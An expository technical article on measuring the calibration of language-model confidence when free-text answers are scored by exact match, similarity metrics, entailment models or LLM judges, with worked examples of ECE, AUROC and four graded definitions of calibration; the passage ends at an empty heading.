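# Measuring the calibration of free-text answers scored by similarity to a reference

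## Calibration and what free text changes about it

Calibration is the match between how sure a forecaster is and how often that forecaster is right. The idea comes from meteorology, where a forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80 per cent of the days given an 80 per cent chance of rain. Researchers now check language models in the same way, to find out whether users can rely on the confidence that comes with an answer. This is simple when every answer is plainly right or wrong, as in a multiple-choice exam. But models mostly answer in their own words, and someone has to decide whether those answers count as right, usually by comparing them with a *reference answer* that the makers of the test accept as right.

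Take the question "What is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy?" It comes, with the reference answer "Photosynthesis", from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), a study of automatic graders. A model might reply in any of these ways:

- "Photosynthesis."
- "The mechanism plants use to transform light into energy is termed the photosynthetic process."
- "Plants convert sunlight into energy through cellular respiration."

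The second reply, from the same study, is a correct paraphrase. The third, made up for this example, is just as fluent but wrong, because respiration releases the energy that photosynthesis stores.

A *correctness function* is any rule that turns an answer and its reference into a score or a label. The strictest in common use is exact match, which converts text to lowercase, removes punctuation and articles, and accepts an answer only if it then appears in the list of references. It gives the three replies 1, 0 and 0, so the correct paraphrase gets the same label as the error.

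Exact match often marks correct answers wrong. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) had people judge the answers of 12 systems to 301 questions. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, scored 12.6 per cent by exact match and 71.4 per cent by human judgment. DPR, an older system that copies its answers out of retrieved passages, rose only from 45.9 to 58.8 per cent, so exact match understated accuracy much more for the system that worded its answers freely. More than half of the answers that failed exact match were equivalent in meaning to the reference. InstructGPT could also be fluent and wrong. When asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, it described Jack Nicholson's win in detail but dated it a year too early.

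### Where confidence comes from

*Confidence* here means a number from 0 to 1 attached to an answer. Either the model generates this number in its response, or an evaluator computes it from the model's outputs.

One source of confidence scores is the model's token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it. This product is flawed as a confidence score because nearly every factor is below 1, so it shrinks as the answer grows. If each token has probability 0.9, a one-token answer gets 0.9 and a twelve-token answer gets 0.9¹², or about 0.28. The paraphrase about plants would get a much lower score than the single word just because it is longer.

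The standard repair is length normalisation, which Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, used to compare sequences of different lengths. For a confidence score, it means averaging the log probabilities of the tokens and exponentiating the result:

confidence = exp[(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N]

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and both answers now get 0.9. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that the practice works in experiments but has little theory behind it. It assumes that uncertainty does not depend on length, but longer answers are sometimes more uncertain.

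Normalisation also fails to solve a deeper problem, which is that the probability applies to a wording rather than a meaning. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The first two answers mean the same thing, so that meaning has a probability of 0.9, but no single string has more than 0.5. A likely string can also be false. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) computes the normalised figure but does not treat it as a probability of success, because models may assign high likelihood to fluent errors.

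*Verbalized confidence* avoids both problems in principle, since the model's output includes an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), an early paper on the method, GPT-3 answers 897 to "What is 952 – 55?" and adds "61%" or "Medium". The method doesn't need token probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that large models tuned on human feedback could often produce verbalized confidences that were better calibrated than their token probabilities, though the gain was less consistent for the open model Llama 2.

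Confidence still exceeded accuracy on average in a later preregistered study of 11 models, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026). *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) drew ten responses per question from three fairly small open models. Fewer than 5 per cent of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the stated values clustered at a few high numbers even for wrong answers. Stronger models need not behave this way. On the 200 multiple-choice questions of *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 used the full range of confidence values.

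*Agreement confidence* comes from asking the same question repeatedly. If seven of ten samples give photosynthesis as the answer, in whatever words, that answer gets a confidence of 0.7. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) defines the underlying quantity as the chance that an independent response gives an equivalent answer, and notes that this is not a probability of being correct, though it tends to track one. Agreement can be too high as an estimate of correctness when a model repeats the same mistake. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found the majority answer wrong in 48 per cent of the cases where at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed. Agreement can also be too low when a question has several right answers, because a well-informed model will spread its samples across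 them. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) gives an example in which this spread lowers confidence to 0.3 with no loss of accuracy.

### Calibration for right-or-wrong labels

None of these numbers is calibrated by construction, so one has to check. For answers that are either right or wrong, the definition is

P(correct | confidence = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1.

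In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain that if a model is calibrated, we would expect 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 to be correct. A single answer therefore cannot show whether a model is calibrated, because even a calibrated model gets one in five of its answers at that confidence wrong.

Calibration also depends on which answers go into the pool. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of four answers, all with confidence 0.8, whose true chances of being right are 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The average is 0.8, so the pool is perfectly calibrated. But the model is right 65 per cent of the time for a user who only asks questions like the first two, and 95 per cent of the time for a user who only asks questions like the last two.

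In practice, few answers share exactly the same confidence, so evaluators group them into bins. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a meteorological table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. It rained after eight of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49 per cent. Here is the same exercise for ten invented answers, six right and four wrong, in bins of width 0.2 (two bins are empty).

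| Confidence band | Right answers | Wrong answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.75, 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A *reliability diagram* plots the share of correct answers in each confidence band against the band's average confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. The top band here is at (0.90, 0.60), below the diagonal, so it is overconfident. The bottom band is at (0.30, 0.50), above the diagonal, so it is underconfident.

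*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average absolute gap, with each band weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right_b − average confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in band b and N the total. For the ten answers this gives 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.20. The absolute value matters. Average confidence over all ten is 0.72 and accuracy is 0.60, a difference of only 0.12, because the underconfident band offsets part of the overconfidence elsewhere.

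The result also depends on the bands. The same ten answers give an ECE of 0.32 with bands of width 0.1, and 0.12 with a single band. Chance also has a large effect with so few answers. A model whose answers are right 90 per cent of the time will still get three or fewer out of five right about 8 per cent of the time. The ECE is therefore only an estimate, and Silva Filho and colleagues prefer to read its first E as "estimated".

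### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

A model can be well calibrated and still be bad at the task. If it gets three answers in ten right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.3, its ECE is zero. Guo and colleagues showed that a more accurate model can also be worse calibrated. They compared a small image classifier of an older design with a much deeper modern one. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy.

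*ConfidenceBench* reports the same separation among 15 recent language models, but on weaker evidence. It uses the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and the 0-or-1 label, which mixes calibration with other things. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, ranks second to Claude Opus 4.6, but both score 0.103 to three decimal places. A more telling result is that five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by picking one of four options at random and always reporting 25 per cent confidence.

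*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates better answers from worse ones. The common measure for right-or-wrong labels is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The three right answers at 0.90 and above outrank all four wrong ones, the two at 0.75 and 0.70 outrank two each, and the one at 0.35 outranks one. That makes 17 of the 24 pairs, an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.5 for random ranking.

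Replacing all ten confidences with 0.6, the model's overall accuracy, lowers ECE from 0.20 to zero and AUROC to 0.5. The confidences are then perfectly calibrated by ECE, but they no longer help anyone decide which answer to check. If every right answer instead gets 0.5 and every wrong one 0.4, AUROC is a perfect 1, but ECE in the same bands rises to 0.46. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it unchanged. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for this reason, since stated confidences and agreement rates do not share a reliable scale.

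Something close to the constant-confidence case happens in real training. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibrated confidence, which lowered ECE but did not raise AUROC. The model had shifted its confidence among a few values it used often, enough to correct the average. Its accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower.

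Sources of confidence can also differ when their ECEs are nearly equal. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), agreement had more than twice the resolution of verbalized confidence, meaning that accuracy varied far more from one confidence level to the next. But their ECEs were 0.043 and 0.036, and a signal read from the model's internal states had an ECE of 0.037, differences that chance could explain. Judging by ECE alone, the choice of signal would hardly seem to matter. The pooled ECE figures come from somewhat different sets of questions, so they are not strictly comparable.

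### The missing label

All of this takes for granted a label that is either 0 or 1, and correct. With free text neither can be assumed.

Labeling errors directly change the measured calibration. Suppose that two of the six right answers in the table are paraphrases, one in the top band and one in the middle, and that exact match marks both as wrong. The share right drops to 0.40 in the top band and 0.33 in the middle one, and ECE doubles from 0.20 to 0.40, even though the model has not changed. With Kamalloo and colleagues' figures for InstructGPT, an average confidence of 0.71 would almost exactly match the share of answers that people judged right, but it would look overconfident by more than 58 percentage points under exact match.

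A better grader would reduce such errors, but many answers would still fit neither label. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, sort answers into eight ordered classes, from exact to contradictory. If a model is asked to name three cities in Europe, many different sets of three are fully correct, whatever the reference lists. But the model may name only two, or name three and add a city on another continent. An accept-or-reject label treats such an answer as entirely right or entirely wrong, and doesn't show what is missing or mistaken.

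When a long answer can be partly correct, a single confidence score has two possible meanings, as Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*. A confidence of 0.7 may mean a 70 per cent chance that the answer is entirely right, or it may mean certainty that the answer is 70 per cent right. These meanings need different tests, and the binary definition of calibration covers only the first.

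Evaluators therefore often use a *graded score* between 0 and 1. This may be a *similarity score*, which measures how close the answer is to the reference in words or meaning, or a rating from an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to decide whether the answer agrees with the reference. Such scores can replace the labels in the ECE formula, but the "share right" in each band then becomes an average score, and an average of 0.60 can come from three answers that score 1 and two that score 0, or from five that score 0.60. The scores are also imperfect measurements. Yotkova and colleagues note that similarity metrics may give a high score to an answer that contradicts the reference and a low score to a correct paraphrase. A gap between confidence and score can therefore come from the model's confidence or from errors in scoring, and the formula does not separate the two.

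## What calibration can mean when correctness is a matter of degree

Huang and colleagues distinguish two readings of a confidence score, the chance that an answer is fully correct and the degree to which it is correct. A third is the chance that the answer reaches a given score. Suppose a grader gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one, and that a model has a 50, 30 and 20 per cent chance of these scores on some group of questions. The chance of full marks is 0.5, the expected score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the chance of at least half marks is 0.8. Each of these is an accurate confidence for some purpose, but an evaluator who compares it with one of the other two will find an error of up to 0.3 where there is none.

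Weather forecasters have the same difficulty when they predict how much rain will fall rather than whether it will rain. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, note that calibration has one clear meaning for yes-or-no outcomes but many for outcomes measured on a scale. Four of these meanings matter for graded answers.

### Four definitions

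Write S for the score of an answer, between 0 and 1, and C for the confidence attached to it.

*Threshold calibration* at a chosen score t means that

P(S ≥ t | C = c) = c, for every value c that the confidence takes.

If confidence is calibrated against a score threshold t, then 70 per cent of answers with confidence 0.7 score at least t. Confidence is then the chance that an answer is fully correct if t = 1, or good enough if t is lower.

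*Mean calibration* means that

E[S | C = c] = c, for every such c.

Answers with confidence 0.7 now have to score 0.7 on average. No single one of them has to score 0.7.

*Distribution calibration* asks for more than one number. The model has to supply a probability for each possible score, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the example above. If q is the whole list and q_s the probability it gives to score s, the requirement is

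P(S = s | forecast q) = q_s, for every score s and every list q that the model supplies.

So among all answers that come with the list 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, half get full marks, 30 per cent get half marks and the rest get nothing. Statisticians call this auto-calibration. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) describes it as the case in which outcomes look just like random draws from the forecast. Language models don't normally produce such lists, but Huang and colleagues built them in two ways. In the first, they had a model grade its own answer several times without seeing the reference, and counted how often it gave each grade. In the second, they sampled further answers to the same question and counted how often each degree of similarity to the original answer occurred.

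*Rank calibration* means that the expected similarity score, E[S | C = c], rises strictly as the confidence c rises. Only the order of the confidence values matters, so they can fall outside the range 0 to 1. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed this definition because common measures of uncertainty have no shared range. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread over different meanings, went above 100 in the paper's tests, while other measures cannot exceed 1.

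### Two models that always report 0.6

Two hypothetical models show how much the definitions can differ in their results. Both give every answer a confidence of 0.6. One, the steady model, scores exactly 0.6 every time, while the other, the all-or-nothing model, scores 1 on 60 per cent of its answers and 0 on the rest.

| Quantity compared with the confidence of 0.6 | Steady model | Gap | All-or-nothing model | Gap |
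|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Share scoring at least 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Share scoring at least 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Both models are mean-calibrated, but no threshold t makes the steady model calibrated. At t = 0.5 all of its answers pass, so it is underconfident by 0.4. At t = 0.7 none of the same answers pass, so it is overconfident by 0.6.

A standard identity explains how its average can still be right. The mean of a score between 0 and 1 equals the share of answers that reach t, averaged over all values of t:

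E[S | C = c] = ∫₀¹ P(S ≥ t | C = c) dt

For the steady model, the confidence is 0.4 too low at thresholds up to 0.6 and 0.6 too high above that. Averaged over all thresholds, these errors are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in one direction and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in the other, so they cancel. Mean calibration is therefore threshold calibration on average. A model can be mean-calibrated and still have large errors at every threshold.

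The all-or-nothing model passes at every t above 0. Leaving aside confidences of exactly 0 or 1, only a model of this kind can do so with a single number. If the share of answers reaching t is the same for every t up to 1, then every answer scores either 0 or 1, which is equivalent to right-or-wrong grading.

To be distribution-calibrated, the steady model would have to put probability 1 on a score of 0.6, and the all-or-nothing model would have to put probability 0.6 on a score of 1 and probability 0.4 on a score of 0. Swapping these forecasts would leave each model's predicted average correct but make its predicted distribution wrong.

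Both models satisfy rank calibration trivially here because there is only one confidence value, just as a constant confidence can have an ECE of zero. Rank calibration is much more sensitive to noise. If the confidence varied at random between 0.59 and 0.61 while the average score stayed at 0.6, the confidence would always be within 0.01 of the average score, but rank calibration would fail completely because higher confidence would no longer go with higher scores.

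### Which properties imply which

Distribution calibration is the strongest of the four. Suppose a model has it, and let m(q) = Σ s × q_s be the average score that the forecast q implies. Among answers with forecast q, each score s occurs with frequency q_s, so the average score is m(q). Several different forecasts may imply the same average c. But the answers under each of them average c, so the answers pooled together do too:

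E[S | m(q) = c] = c

A model that reports m(q) as its confidence is therefore mean-calibrated. By the same argument, a model that reports the probability q gives to scores of t or more is calibrated for that threshold, whatever the value of t. In the opening example, one distribution-calibrated forecast provides all three numbers, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, and each is calibrated in its own sense.

Gneiting and Resin prove the general result, which also covers quantiles. It does not hold for some quantities computed from a forecast, such as measures of spread. Suppose a model predicts a score of 0.2 with certainty for half of its answers and 0.8 with certainty for the other half, and is always right. Every forecast has a spread of zero, but the answers grouped by that spread include scores of both 0.2 and 0.8.

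Neither mean calibration nor threshold calibration implies the other. With a confidence of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5, mean calibration allows the share of answers that pass to be anywhere from just over 20 per cent (if those answers score 1 and the rest score just under 0.5) to 100 per cent, as with the steady model. Threshold calibration fixes that share at 60 per cent, but the average score can be anywhere from 0.3 (if the passing answers score exactly 0.5 and the rest score 0) to just under 0.8 (if the passing answers score 1 and the rest score just under 0.5).

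A tempting shortcut is to check a forecast distribution one score level at a time. An evaluator would collect all the answers for which the model gave a score of 1 a probability of 0.25, check that a quarter of them scored 1, and repeat this for each level and each probability. Huang and colleagues define calibration for long answers in this way, as the basis for a measure they call ECE-M. It is a weaker condition than distribution calibration. A counterexample from Gneiting and Resin uses three forecasts that occur equally often. Here it is with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 as the levels:

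| Forecast probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 | Actual frequencies | Forecast average | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.65 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.55 |

The forecasts pass the check at every score level and every threshold. For instance, the top two rows both give a score of 1 a probability of 0.25, and it occurs with frequencies of 0.1 and 0.4, which average 0.25. In the bottom row, the forecast and the frequency are both 0.5. Yet all three forecast averages are wrong, the middle one by 0.15. Their order is also wrong, since the answers with the highest forecast average score lower on average than those in the middle row. The level-by-level check does not detect these errors because it pools different forecasts that give a level the same probability, and their errors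 cancel.

Mean calibration implies rank calibration, because if answers with confidence c score c on average, answers with higher confidence score higher on average. The converse doesn't hold, since confidences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 whose answers average 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are in the right order but far too low.

Threshold calibration does not guarantee that the average score rises with confidence. Suppose an answer counts as correct if it scores at least 0.5. Answers at confidence 0.6 score 1 in 60 per cent of cases and 0.4 in the rest, while answers at confidence 0.8 score 0.5 in 80 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest. Both groups are threshold-calibrated, but the average score falls from 0.76 to 0.40 as confidence rises.

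### From a ranking back to a mean

Rank calibration is weaker than mean calibration, but the two are closely related. *Uncertainty in Language Models* proves for right-or-wrong labels that a rank-calibrated measure becomes a calibrated confidence once its values are suitably remapped. The proof uses the 0-or-1 labels only to equate the probability of a correct answer with the average label, so it carries over to graded scores if we use the average score at confidence c, r(c) = E[S | C = c], throughout.

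1. Rank calibration means that r rises strictly, so no two confidence values have the same r(c). Knowing r(C) is therefore as informative as knowing C.
2. It follows that E[S | r(C) = r(c)] = E[S | C = c] = r(c). Replacing each confidence c with r(c) thus gives a mean-calibrated confidence. It lies between 0 and 1 because the scores do.
3. No other order-preserving replacement works. If g rises strictly and g(C) is mean-calibrated, then g(c) = E[S | g(C) = g(c)] = E[S | C = c] = r(c).
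4. Conversely, take a mean-calibrated C and apply any strictly rising function h. The answers now labelled h(c) still average c, which rises with h(c), so h(C) is rank-calibrated.

Rank calibration is therefore mean calibration up to a relabelling of the confidence values. The two errors can still differ greatly in size. The same paper shows that, for right-or-wrong labels, the rank-calibration error and the ECE can each take any value above 0 and up to one half, whatever the value of the other. The relabelling also does not recover the distribution of scores, because r(c) is 0.6 for both the steady and the all-or-nothing model.

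In practice nobody knows r, so an evaluator has to estimate it from answers that already have scores. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software toolkit for estimating uncertainty, does this in its demonstration app. It sorts uncertainty values into bins and displays each bin's average quality score, such as ROUGE-L (a measure of word overlap), as the confidence. The result depends heavily on how many scored answers are used and how diverse they are.

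Bins can also change the ranking of answers, since one bin may have a lower average than the bin below it. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) therefore offer a second version based on isotonic regression, which keeps the answers in their original order by fitting a curve that never reverses direction. Both versions are meant to achieve mean calibration, since the confidence they produce estimates expected quality.

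### Which decision needs which property

A tool that either sends an answer to a customer or passes the question to an employee needs the probability that the answer is good enough. This requires threshold calibration at the score that counts as good enough. Suppose a good answer brings a gain of 1 and a bad one a loss of 4. If p is the probability that an answer is good, sending it breaks even when p = 4(1 − p), or p = 0.8. The rule has two cut-offs, one for the score and one for the confidence. Huang and colleagues use the same pair in their selective answering scheme, where a model answers only if it is confident enough that the answer will reach a set level of correctness.

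This rule can fail when the confidence is mean-calibrated. If a score of 0.5 is good enough, the tool should send every answer from the steady model, but it blocks them all because their confidence of 0.6 is below the break-even chance of 0.8. If an answer must score 0.7 to be good enough and the break-even chance is 0.5, the tool sends every answer even though none is good enough.

Exact calibration is not essential here if the user can move the cut-off. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) shows that when the true probability never falls as the stated one rises, a suitable cut-off removes all the loss from miscalibration. If answers with a stated confidence of 0.93 are good enough 80 per cent of the time, the tool should send answers from 0.93 upwards. This requires that the chance of passing the score threshold never falls as stated confidence rises. Rank calibration orders the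 average scores, which is a different condition. Finding the right cut-off requires scored answers, just as recalibration does.

Mean calibration is useful for decisions that depend on expected quality. If each passed test in a programming task is worth the same amount, a developer can choose between two candidate programs by comparing the share of tests each is expected to pass. Mean calibration is enough only when an answer's value is proportional to its score. Suppose an editor needs no time for an answer that scores 1, 15 minutes to repair one that scores 0.5, and 20 minutes to rewrite one that scores 0. A batch in which every answer scores 0.5 takes 15 minutes per answer. A batch split evenly between scores of 1 and 0 has the same average score but takes an average of 10 minutes per answer.

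Predicting the editing time requires the probability of each score, so the forecast needs distribution calibration. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) turns this into a general principle for classifiers, which is that a decision maker should be able to calculate the expected loss of a decision rule from the predictions alone. A distribution-calibrated forecast allows this for any loss that depends on the score.

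Sorting answers for review requires only rank calibration, provided the confidence varies. *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* (Flores, Ernst and Cheung, 2025) gives the example of prompting users to check outputs with low confidence. A reviewer with time for 100 of 1,000 answers wants the 100 with the lowest expected scores and can ignore the confidence values themselves. Vashurin and colleagues similarly note that raw uncertainty scores are good for ranking but can confuse an end user who wants to know how good an answer is. Ranking by expected score is less suitable when the review is meant to catch complete failures. Answers from the steady model and the all-or-nothing model would rank equally, although only the all-or-nothing model ever fails completely.

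### The objection that a score is not a probability

Huang and colleagues object to treating a graded score as the target of calibration. They argue that when a model is certain its answer is 70 per cent correct, the 70 per cent is the model's grade for the answer, not its confidence in that grade. Calibration originally compared a probability with a frequency, and a score of 0.7 does not mean that an event happens 70 per cent of the time.

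Forecasts of an average can be calibrated, although mean calibration doesn't measure uncertainty around that average, as the steady and all-or-nothing models show. A probability is the average of a label that is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, so with right-or-wrong labels mean calibration becomes the ordinary definition. Gneiting and Resin treat forecasts of means and of probabilities within one framework and ask whether a user can take either at face value. For example, forecasts of 20 millimetres of rain are too high on average if the days they cover average less than that, even though 20 millimetres is not a probability.

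Some graded scores can also be read literally as probabilities. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, interpret confidence as the model's "predicted degree of correctness" and apply ECE to partial credit. In one of their tasks, each instruction has three to five constraints that a program can check, and the score is the share that the response satisfies. If a response satisfies three out of five, a constraint picked at random is satisfied with probability 0.6. A mean-calibrated confidence is then the chance that a randomly picked constraint is satisfied. The researchers asked the models for the expected share of satisfied constraints, so that the confidence and the score refer to the same quantity. If they had asked for the chance of a fully correct response, they would have needed to compare the replies with the share of responses that scored 1.

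Yang and colleagues found that, on 500 of these instructions, Qwen2.5-72B had a higher average score than the smaller Qwen2.5-7B (55.1 against 44.1 per cent) and an ECE 5.8 percentage points lower. When they compared only responses on which both models had the same score, the smaller model had the lower ECE, by 3.2 points. They conclude that comparing raw ECE partly favours the more accurate model. This concern is reasonable, but matching by score changes what ECE measures. Calibration concerns the average score of answers given at each confidence level, so selecting answers by their score can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. For example, a model with a constant confidence of 0.7 and an average score of 0.7 has an ECE of zero. Reweighting its answers until they average 0.5, as another of the paper's methods does to match a weaker model, raises the ECE to 0.2.

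The reply to the objection is weaker for scores that don't count anything. Nothing in a typical similarity score determines how far apart 0.6 and 0.7 should be, and an evaluator could square every score without changing which answers rank as more similar to the reference. The steady model's average would then drop to 0.36 while the all-or-nothing model's stayed at 0.6, so only the all-or-nothing model would remain mean-calibrated. Squaring can also change rank calibration. Answers that always score 0.6 have a higher average than answers that score 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, but after squaring the averages are 0.36 and 0.5, which reverses the order. Threshold calibration stays the same if the threshold is squared too, because S ≥ 0.5 and S² ≥ 0.25 select the same answers. Distribution calibration also stays the same, since squaring only relabels the score levels. For such scores, a finding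 of mean or rank calibration holds only on the scale the evaluator used.

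## What similarity scores measure and where they err

Similarity scores can rank answers wrongly, with false ones above true ones. Which mistakes a score makes depends on how it turns two texts into a number. Take four replies to the question "What is the capital of Australia?", with the reference answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra":

- Paraphrase: "Canberra serves as the Australian seat of government."
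- Long reply: "Many people expect Sydney or Melbourne, but the capital of Australia is Canberra, which parliament chose in 1908 as a compromise between the two cities."
- Negation: "The capital of Australia is not Canberra."
- Near miss: "The capital of Australia is Sydney."

The paraphrase and the long reply are right, and the negation and the near miss are wrong.

### Word overlap

*ROUGE-L*, a 2004 measure for grading summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, then

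precision = L / (words in the answer)

recall = L / (words in the reference)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The negation has seven words, including all six words of the reference in order, so its precision is 6/7, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.92. Adding "not" reverses the meaning but lowers F1 by only 0.08. The near miss shares five of its six words with the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.83. The table also gives the scores when the reference is just the word "Canberra".

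| Reply | Correct? | F1, full sentence as reference | Recall, full sentence | F1, "Canberra" as reference | Recall, "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Yes | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Long reply | Yes | 0.39 | 1 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Negation | No | 0.92 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Near miss | No | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |

With the full sentence as reference, F1 scores both wrong replies higher than both right ones. Recall ignores extra words in the answer, so it gives full marks to the long reply but also to the negation. Recall does best with the one-word reference, where it errs only on the negation. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that most reference answers in the question sets they used had only one or two words. But as Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting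 Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, a model can still get full recall by listing several wrong answers alongside the right one, such as "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra".

Other overlap measures treat word order differently. ROUGE-1 and the F1 score of the SQuAD reading test count shared words in any order, so "Australia is the capital of Canberra" would match the reference perfectly. ROUGE-2 and BLEU, a measure from machine translation, count shared runs of consecutive words. Ielanskyi and colleagues noticed that widely used code for these two measures returns zero if either text is shorter than two words for ROUGE-2 or four for BLEU, so the answer "Canberra" scores zero even when the reference is also "Canberra".

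### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network assigns to a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings or uses get similar vectors. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

*BERTScore* compares texts token by token. It matches each answer token to the most similar reference token and averages the similarities to get precision. Matching each reference token to the most similar answer token gives recall, and F1 combines the two. *SentenceBERT* represents each whole text as a single vector and scores the answer by the cosine similarity between its vector and the reference's.

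Either method should raise the paraphrase's score, because "seat of government" and "capital" have related meanings. The near miss can still score high. Suppose five of its six tokens match the reference at 0.95 and "Sydney" matches "Canberra" at only 0.5. BERTScore would still be (5 × 0.95 + 0.5) / 6 = 0.875, and it may well be higher, since both words name Australian cities. The negation can also score high because it adds only one token to a near-perfect match, although an encoder trained on contradictions may separate the sentences better. The long reply loses BERTScore precision because most of its extra words have no close match in the reference. SentenceBERT encodes the whole reply as one vector, so the added history can lower that score too.

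### Entailment models and LLM judges

An entailment model estimates the probability that one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. If the reference is the premise and the reply is the hypothesis, the model should reject the negation and the near miss, since the reference contradicts them. It should also reject the long reply, because the reference does not mention 1908. Swapping premise and hypothesis would make the model accept the long reply, but also a version of it with the wrong year.

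*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) traces this problem to two different criteria. Under *reference faithfulness*, an answer fails if it makes any claim the reference does not support. Under *factual correctness*, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific claim is false. Both criteria give the same result for a bare correct answer, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail added. Their results differ when the added detail is true, as in the long reply.

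An LLM judge can apply either criterion, depending on the prompt. One common prompt gives the judge the question, the expected answer and the proposed answer, and asks for a yes or no on whether the two answers mean the same thing in the context of the question. A capable judge should classify the paraphrase, the negation and the near miss correctly. Its verdict on the long reply is less certain, because that reply adds facts that the expected answer doesn't include.

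Valjakka and colleagues tested how much the wording of a judge's prompt matters, using 900 answers that three open models gave to 300 questions. For most combinations of judge and answering model, asking about factual correctness instead of faithfulness brought the verdicts closer to human labels and reduced the surplus of right answers marked wrong. The seven judges included the recent models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. A judge's capability alone did not determine how strongly a faithfulness prompt biased it.

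### Agreement with people

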